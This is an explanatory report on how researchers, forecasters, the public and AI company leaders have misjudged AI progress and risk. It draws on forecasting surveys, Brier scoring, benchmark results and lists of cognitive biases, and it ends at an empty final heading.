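# How experts, the public and the AI industry misjudge AI risk, and which biases delay safety work

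## What counts as misjudging AI risk, and how can an error be shown?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, from fraud and cyberattacks to human extinction. AI researchers, professional forecasters, campaigners, company executives and members of the public all judge this risk, and governments and laboratories rely on their judgements when deciding how much testing to require or whether to hold back a new system. These judgements differ so widely that many must be wrong. For about two decades, psychologists and AI researchers have tried to work out who is wrong, whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk, and why.

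The debate involves two kinds of prediction. A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and people can check it once that date arrives. A risk estimate is a probability that AI will cause a stated harm. When the harm is extinction, nobody can check the estimate in time for the answer to be useful.

Some forecasts of AI capabilities have been far off. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Their combined answer gave even odds in 27 years, or around 2050. OpenAI released a solution to one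 of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years after the survey, in September 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

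Even a gap as wide as twenty-seven years against three can't be called an error until someone has said what was being forecast and what would count as its coming true. A later forecast of nearly the same thing shows why. In August and September 2025, the 277 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On the question as written, the 10% was if anything too high. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication, so no proof from 2026 can count before late 2028. Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster who explains his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, spotted this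 rule and put the 2027 figure at 2%. He will score well on the question, but a reader who took his 2%, or the experts' 10%, as a view of what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

### Bias, scatter, values and insincerity

A bias is a systematic error that pushes judgements in one direction, unlike random error, which has no direction. Suppose ten researchers predict when a milestone will arrive, and it arrives in 2030. If five say 2026 and five say 2034, all ten are wrong but their average is exactly right. If all ten give dates between 2036 and 2045, their average is also too late, which is a reason to look for something that pushed them all the same way.

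People also disagree because they want different things. Two people can both put the chance of extinction at 5% and still disagree about whether the benefits of AI justify that risk, without either being mistaken about AI. Arguments about risk often blur the difference between values and factual errors. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) collects dozens of objections to worrying about AI, including the view that it would be good if more advanced beings replaced humanity. Most people find this view repellent, but no forecast could refute it because it is a judgement about what matters.

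A false statement about risk is a misjudgment only if the speaker believes it. Yampolskiy, writing about conflicts of interest, recalls tobacco representatives who for years assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies that denied the link to climate change "despite knowing better". On his account, the oil companies had judged the evidence correctly but said otherwise. The same passage quotes Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. That man has misjudged, through motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one wants while honestly believing one has weighed the evidence.

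Outsiders can seldom tell the two apart, and guessing from a person's job is risky. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's more optimistic panellists treated this as solid evidence. The pessimists mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one of them cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. A rival company produced the Navier–Stokes solution about twenty months after Hassabis spoke. Anyone who discounted his remark because of his job rejected the more accurate forecast.

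### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The most direct way to show an error is to write forecasts down, wait, and mark them. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

A lower score is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25. If it doesn't happen, the first scores 0.01 and the second still scores 0.25.

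A careful forecaster can get a poor score of 0.81 on one question and still do well over ten. If she says 10% each time, she should expect the event to happen about once. She would then score 0.81 once and 0.01 nine times, an average of 0.09, while someone who says 50% every time averages 0.25. Squaring the errors also encourages honesty, because a person who really believes 10% gets a better expected score by saying 10% than by giving a higher or lower number.

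The word superforecaster comes from scores of this kind and means a person with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Philip Tetlock and his collaborators first used it for the most accurate 2% of entrants in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That accuracy may not extend to forecasts fifteen years ahead, or carry over from elections and treaties to a technology with little history behind it.

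Superforecasters rely heavily on base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, as starting points for their forecasts. Choosing a base rate takes judgement. Mathematicians had solved one Millennium Prize Problem since the prizes were announced in 2000, which suggests a rate of one solution in 25 years. Mayland objected that the problems are on average about a century old, so the true rate is much slower. Both rates come from a time when only humans were working on the problems, and any base rate is less reliable when something new could change it. Mayland allowed for this and forecast 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. There are no past cases of human extinction, and forecasters disagree about what, if anything, follows from that.

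One surprise does not show that the researchers who said 27 years reasoned badly. Their figure was the point of even odds, so they had given some probability to much earlier dates, and unlikely things do happen to people who reason well. Anyone judging a forecast afterwards is also prone to hindsight bias, which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in the chapter that did most to start this subject, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In a 1995 experiment based on a real lawsuit, Kamin and Rachlinski gave people the facts a city had when it decided not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge, and asked whether a flood had been foreseeable. Of those who heard only those facts, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also heard that a flood had followed, 57% thought it so likely that the city had been negligent.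 Telling people to guard against hindsight made no difference. The answer "2050" may not have been foolish in 2023, even though it looks foolish after November 2026.

Repeated surprises in the same direction can be evidence of bias. Suppose a forecaster gives, for each of ten AI milestones, the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. If the forecasts are unbiased and the milestones are independent, the chance that all ten arrive early is one in 1,024. But AI milestones are often not independent, because a single advance in training methods can bring forward progress in mathematics, coding and biology together. Ten early arrivals with one cause are closer to one surprise than to ten. The case for bias is therefore stronger when the misses cover different subjects, several years and forecasters who did not copy one another.

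A bias can be towards certainty rather than towards predicting too early or too late. Alpert and Raiffa, in work that Yudkowsky cites, asked their subjects a total of 1,000 general knowledge questions and had them give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer. About 20 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Some were too high and others too low, but nearly every subject's ranges must have been too narrow.

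AI forecasts show both patterned and mixed errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found a pattern in which superforecasters, the public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back on forecasts for 2025 that were about right on benchmark scores, too low on company revenue and too high on how much the public would care. These errors don't point to a single bias.

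Scoring forecasts can show that a group was too slow, but not whether it reasoned badly or simply lacked information that insiders had. Scoring also cannot settle who is right about extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists forecast both AI capabilities and the probability of extinction, and only the near-term questions have come due. Waiting longer would not help much. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 50%. If extinction happens, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, the first person will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 50%, so more than seventy years of waiting will favour the first by less than two to one.

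Checking a capability forecast against the outcome also doesn't settle a risk estimate. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Another interpretation, in Understanding AI, is that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Both sides accept that the proof is correct and that it came early.

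### Contradictions and irrelevant influences

Some errors can be shown before anyone knows the outcome, because if two answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The task group gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the occupation group gave a 50% chance by 2116.

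Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the 69-year gap. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and may have pictured robots in actual use, although the question asked only about what was feasible. Part of the gap may therefore come from the two groups answering different questions, but it is hard to believe that this explains all of it.

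Probability theory provides a stricter check, because an event together with a further detail can never be more likely than the event alone. Yudkowsky describes a study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities. By the same rule, we can tell without waiting until 2100 that anyone who rates extinction from AI this century as more likely than extinction from all causes combined has made a mistake.

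We can't tell from a contradiction which answer to keep. Consistency also proves little by itself, since a person can be consistent and still badly wrong.

The remaining method is to change something that should not affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked how probable a milestone would be by then. They gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. For machines that outperform humans at every task, people given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, and people given fixed years put it 34 years away. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused only by wording. The versions were assigned at random, so the wording is the only plausible explanation for a gap that large. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which version is more accurate, and they average the two.

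It is harder to test whether funding and jobs bias risk estimates, because nobody assigns them at random. If employees of AI companies give lower estimates than outsiders, their salaries may have swayed them, but it may also be that worried people decline to work there, or that employees know something reassuring that outsiders don't. Similarly, researchers in the survey who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to overtake humans 11 years earlier than the rest did. The gap alone doesn't show which group is further from the truth, or whether it is due to geography or something associated with it. A better test would have to follow the same people before and after they change employers, or assign the incentive at random.

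Of the three methods, only checking for contradictions and for irrelevant influences works on extinction estimates, because neither requires knowing the outcome. These checks can show that an estimate is unreliable, but not whether it is too high or too low. If a person's estimate doubles when an interviewer rewords the question, the true figure could still be above both answers or below both.

### The early lists of biases

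The people who founded this subject mostly took biases that psychologists had found in other settings and argued that the same biases would distort judgements about catastrophe, which was easier than any of the approaches above.

Yudkowsky's chapter covers about a dozen biases. One is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody remembers an extinction, so people may underrate the chance of one. Another is scope insensitivity, giving nearly the same concern to harms of very different size. The experiments behind these claims concern flood insurance, seabirds, dice and students' thesis deadlines, so applying them to human extinction relies on an analogy, though it may well be a good one. The chapter's best evidence about AI is an error Yudkowsky admits. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the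 most likely year, but by 2008 he thought this "complete gibberish" because nothing had ever justified so narrow a range.

People who expect an upheaval were also accused of bias, and just as early. At the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, James Hughes gave a talk called "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases", which set out a typology of millennial beliefs across cultures.

In 2018 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted a shorter list of biases for a research agenda on AI and human survival. Many famous bias experiments had by then failed when other psychologists repeated them, so Critch kept to effects that had held up. A pooled analysis of 53 experiments supported the illusion of control, people's belief that they control events more than they do. Another, of 208 experiments, supported the mere-exposure effect, a growing fondness for whatever is familiar.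 A prospective co-author asked him to remove the list, arguing that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology, and it stayed out of the agenda. This standard was an improvement, but it still selected for biases that are robust in general, and Critch's closest example to AI was research on software teams that kept putting effort into failing designs.

Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sorts sceptics of AI risk into types, such as non-experts, experts in the wrong field and people with a conflict of interest. It also sorts their objections into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Yampolskiy answers most of the objections, usually in a sentence or two. But he models his analysis on climate change denial, recommends education as the remedy, and writes that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. This reasoning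 doesn't allow for an informed sceptic. He also cites the consensus of AI safety researchers against the deniers, but when sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that nobody gets to vote on facts. Either rule might be defensible, but he applies each only where it helps his case, which is close to what he accuses the sceptics of doing.

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) give the longest list, describing how each of some twenty biases could affect the public, developers and policymakers. These are possible effects, not demonstrated ones, and the same bias could push people in either direction. Availability might lead someone who has just watched a film about killer robots to overrate the danger, and someone who cannot recall an extinction to underrate it. Optimism and pessimism share an entry. Davies and Roy-Stang note that psychologists have named more than 200 such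 biases without an agreed way to classify them. With that many to choose from, one can find a bias to fit any opinion about AI, whether or not the opinion is correct.

Even a well-established bias may be weaker outside the laboratory. In the best-known test of the conjunction fallacy, well over 80% of students judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a replication in which the error rate was 58%, but fell to 33% when there was a small reward for the right answer and to 17% when people could discuss it with two others. AI developers and officials work in teams and have a good deal at stake, so we cannot tell from the student experiments how often they make this error about AI.

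The lists are therefore best read as hypotheses, though it is tempting to use them as verdicts. It is easy to say that a worried researcher has seen too many films, or that a calm one has stock options, but neither remark addresses the researcher's argument. Yudkowsky ends his chapter by telling readers to demolish an opponent's factual errors before mentioning psychology, and warns them, "do not let the argument become about psychology".

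It often takes little work to turn a hypothesis about bias into a measurement. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest, but did not run, a test of whether a year such as 2050 acts as an anchor in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that exceeds the average human in nearly every domain). An anchor is a starting number that people fail to move far enough away from. A researcher could ask a randomly chosen half of a group whether such a system will arrive before 2050, and then ask everyone to name a year. If the people who had heard "2050" gave answers closer to it than the others did, anchoring would have moved their forecasts, and the difference between the two groups would measure the effect in years.

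## Who has misjudged the speed of AI progress, and by how much?

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They had until October to answer 172 questions, and the institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the questions were known, including four about how well AI would do on hard tests.

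Three of the tests are collections of questions that researchers use to compare language models: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

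| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts predicted the four results poorly, and the superforecasters did worse. All four results depended on language models getting better at answering written questions, and two were in competition mathematics, so they are not four separate surprises.

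Both groups expected too much of green technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. On all six of these questions, the superforecasters expected less technical change than the experts did. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology, and the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole set of 38 questions.

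Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but still did no better than extending the trend. The institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

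In an earlier long-term study, cited in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper raised the hope that AI experts would do better, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and computer vision had been regular for many years, even though nobody could predict individual breakthroughs. The 2022 participants had similar trends to work from, and on average their forecasts would have been no less accurate if they had only extended those trends.

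### The expert panel since 2025

Unlike the forecasts made in mid-2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's next project began after good chatbots had become available. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who have answered five or six questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025, with prizes for accuracy. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

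One of the first questions concerned FrontierMath, a set of problems like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. The best AI score at the time was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public thought AI would reach 90% by then. Todd, who sits on the panel, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the median expert's figure more than four years early. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel, but still forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

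The same thing happened more quickly in programming. From 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and Todd puts the best score at the end of that year at 53%. But the test is small. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than they had together.

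METR, a group that tests AI systems, has a better measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time humans typically need for the tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes. The panel forecast time horizons using a stricter 80% success rate.

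When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI time horizons on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives the median predictions for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the year-end forecasts. METR (2026) warns that a different convention for timing the human workers could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25, so the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours means little, but the doubling from 1.5 hours is too large to dismiss in this way.

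In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel's members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards count as 7 and the rise of humanity as 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. In the tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts did. They now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

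Forecasts differed surprisingly little between professions. The institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found a statistically significant gap in 32 of them, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. These results don't support the popular idea that economists doubt rapid AI progress while AI company employees expect it. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons, so where AI progressed faster than the experts forecast, it usually exceeded the public's forecasts by more.

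Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue (roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. A year earlier, 421 people had forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

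Part of that second miss came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on old numbers for OpenAI, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated one explains at most about $3 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in one year, which hardly anyone had thought plausible.

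### AI researchers and the open problems of mathematics

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is part of a series that began in 2016. In each round, researchers estimated the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives the estimates as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18.

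*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that the shorter dates merely continue an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, rather than showing that forecasters have learned. Habit cannot explain the whole series, because a fixed habit would have kept the distance constant, and it has fallen by more than half. But the distance is now 18 years, which is within the habitual range. If the next two rounds also give 18 years, habit will look like a much stronger explanation.

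Researchers' three revisions towards earlier dates are also, by themselves, only weak evidence that their first forecasts were too late and that they have been catching up. Someone who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will next change her mind, so repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of bias. But three revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in four, and the first of these moved the forecast by only two years.

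The forecasts about mathematics are much stronger evidence because they can now be checked against what happened. In 2023 the researchers put the even-odds date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, at around 2050. In December 2024 the forecast moved in the wrong direction, with more than 1,000 researchers giving a median of about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 21 months later. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, according to Hindustan Times.

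The researchers' answer of 2054 for a machine solving a famous maths problem was already odd when they gave it, because the same survey's even-odds date for machines beating humans at *every* task was 2042. Together, the two answers imply that machines would outdo every living mathematician for twelve years before one of them solved a famous problem. That isn't strictly a contradiction, since a machine could be better than all mathematicians and still fail where they had failed, but it is hard to believe that many respondents had this in mind.

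The researchers may have been slow partly because they had no way of seeing some of the relevant work. The survey recruits people who publish at leading academic venues, and its organisers think that staff at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Portfolio also reports a 10% response rate. But well-informed outsiders failed to foresee AI's progress in mathematics too. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who came close, with a forecast he made in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

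### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply widely. The first is that he expected the 2024 speed-up in AI progress to fade. Early in 2025, nobody could be sure whether the faster pace would last. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) said only that capabilities "may recently have advanced even faster than the long-term trend". Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the faster pace continued.

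When growth compounds, a forecast that assumes a pace between the old one and a faster new one can be far too low. Suppose that some measure of AI ability used to double every eight months and has lately been doubling every four. Over the next two years, the old pace would give an eightfold rise (three doublings) and the new pace a 64-fold rise (six doublings). A cautious forecaster who assumes a doubling every six months would predict a 16-fold rise (four doublings), which is too low by a factor of four if the new pace lasts. Her caution is not foolish, since many spurts do fade, and anyone who relies on base rates will expect this one to.

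Todd's other mistake was to think about test scores in straight lines. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and as AI improves it usually traces an S: slow at the bottom, steep in the middle and slow again near the top. To see the steady progress underneath, statisticians convert the score $p$ into log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 2% means 49 failures for each success. Adding one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which brings the failures down to 18 for each success, a score of about 5%. If a model gains one unit in every period, its score goes from 2% to 75% in five periods. Someone who has seen only the first step, from 2% to 5%, and draws a straight line will add three points each time:

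| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain in log-odds | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% |
| Straight line from the first step | 2% | 5% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 17% |

The model in this example improves at the same rate throughout, but the straight-line forecaster expects 17%, sees 75%, and may well conclude that a breakthrough happened around period 3.

Extending a straight line from the middle of the curve produces a forecast that is too high. If a score has just risen from 29% to 53%, adding 24 points per period gives an impossible 101% two periods later. Something similar may have happened with SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. At the start of 2025, some forecasters argued that the score had entered the steep part of its curve. The median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, and the result was 81%. But people who write forecasting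 questions tend to choose tests that AI currently fails, because a test on which it already scores 95% leaves little to forecast. Most questions therefore start near the bottom of the curve, where straight-line forecasts are too low.

The panel's programming forecast looks like an example of this. When the experts answered, the best models had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%. The median forecasts were 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. That is a gain of seven points in the first year and about five a year after that. If the experts had expected the odds of success to keep growing at the first year's rate, their 2030 forecast would have been about 80%. We can't tell from medians how any one person reasoned, but a large group that extrapolated in a straight line would produce numbers much like these.

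The FrontierMath forecasts show a different mistake. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in mid-2025, which the institute gave as its baseline. Even a straight line through those two points reaches 75% during 2027, but the median expert predicted the end of 2030. Those experts must have expected progress to slow down, or thought that the test had a core of problems that AI would not solve for years. The two mistakes are separate, so a forecaster who learned to draw the curve properly could still greatly underestimate the speed of progress.

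Some people also expected a barrier that turned out not to be there. Todd thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, so he gave a low estimate for the Millennium problems despite a fairly high one for FrontierMath. The forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for predicting world events, for much the same reason. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports the reversal.

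Epoch AI found signs of this habit in the written reasons for the 2025 forecasts. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity puzzles, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Several people explained their low forecasts by saying that the test was hard, without extending the trend in its scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. That mistake about companies would have lowered the forecast of even someone who judged the technology perfectly.

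### Where people expected too much

Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines can exaggerate how much people underestimated AI progress. Todd's review includes several forecasts whose deadlines are still to come. One predicted that AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and by October 2026 Todd could already mark it as too slow because AI had passed that score. If a forecast for 2030 was too fast, nobody can confirm that until 2030 arrives.

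A fairer test uses forecasts with a single deadline that has already passed. The 421 forecasts that Epoch AI marked, the same set that the AI Futures Project looked back on, were all for the end of 2025, and on technical tests they were good:

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
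| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (research-style mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |

OpenAI's o3 model partly explains the forecasts' accuracy, because early in the survey it raised the starting scores to 72% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The respondents were also unusual. Most had come through a newsletter and social media posts about AI progress, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

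Company leaders did expect slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted for six months' time happened in six to 18 months. Some of them may have been further off. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Four months after that deadline, the longest software tasks that METR had found an AI could complete 80% of the time were ones that take a person an hour and a half. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has a year left to run. Demis Hassabis made a forecast in August 2025 that would be hard to prove wrong on any date, saying that something one could "sort of reasonably call AGI" might come in five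 to ten years.

The panel's experts expected much slower progress than these leaders did. On average, they predicted that 23% of their colleagues would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The figure therefore shows that the experts doubted the leaders' dates, but it doesn't measure how strongly they doubted them.

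*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself, also overestimated the speed of progress. Todd cites an estimate that actual progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be his one overestimate.

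Older predictions were more clearly wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars from all companies made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips. The panel's median expert now expects 20% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expects 12%.

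Both predictions were about jobs in the physical world, where a system has to cope with rare cases and satisfy regulators, employers and customers before it replaces anyone. Test scores can improve much faster than an industry can reorganise. Understanding AI uses the economist Paul David's example of the electric motor, which was on sale in the 1880s but not common in factories until the 1920s, because owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. On this view, someone can judge AI's abilities correctly and still expect its effects far too early.

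Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in October 2025. He complained of "some over-prediction going on in the industry" and said that the so-called year of AI agents should be called the decade of agents. His complaint looked weaker on test scores within a few months, when AI overtook the panel's programming forecast. His point about slow adoption has held up better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. But most people on the panel underestimated adoption. They thought that AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

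People can also overestimate how much AI is helping them now. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each of 246 software tasks. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The sample was small, and the setting was hard for AI because the programmers already knew the code intimately. Even so, they got the direction of the effect wrong on work they had done themselves.

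METR later repeated the exercise with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error still included no effect. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many programmers disliked working without AI so much that they held back tasks they might have had to do unaided, and AI probably helped most on those tasks. The slowdown measured with the tools of early 2025 was out of date within a year, but the finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed is still a reason to distrust enthusiasts and sceptics whose main evidence is how AI feels to use.

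### Faster progress and greater danger

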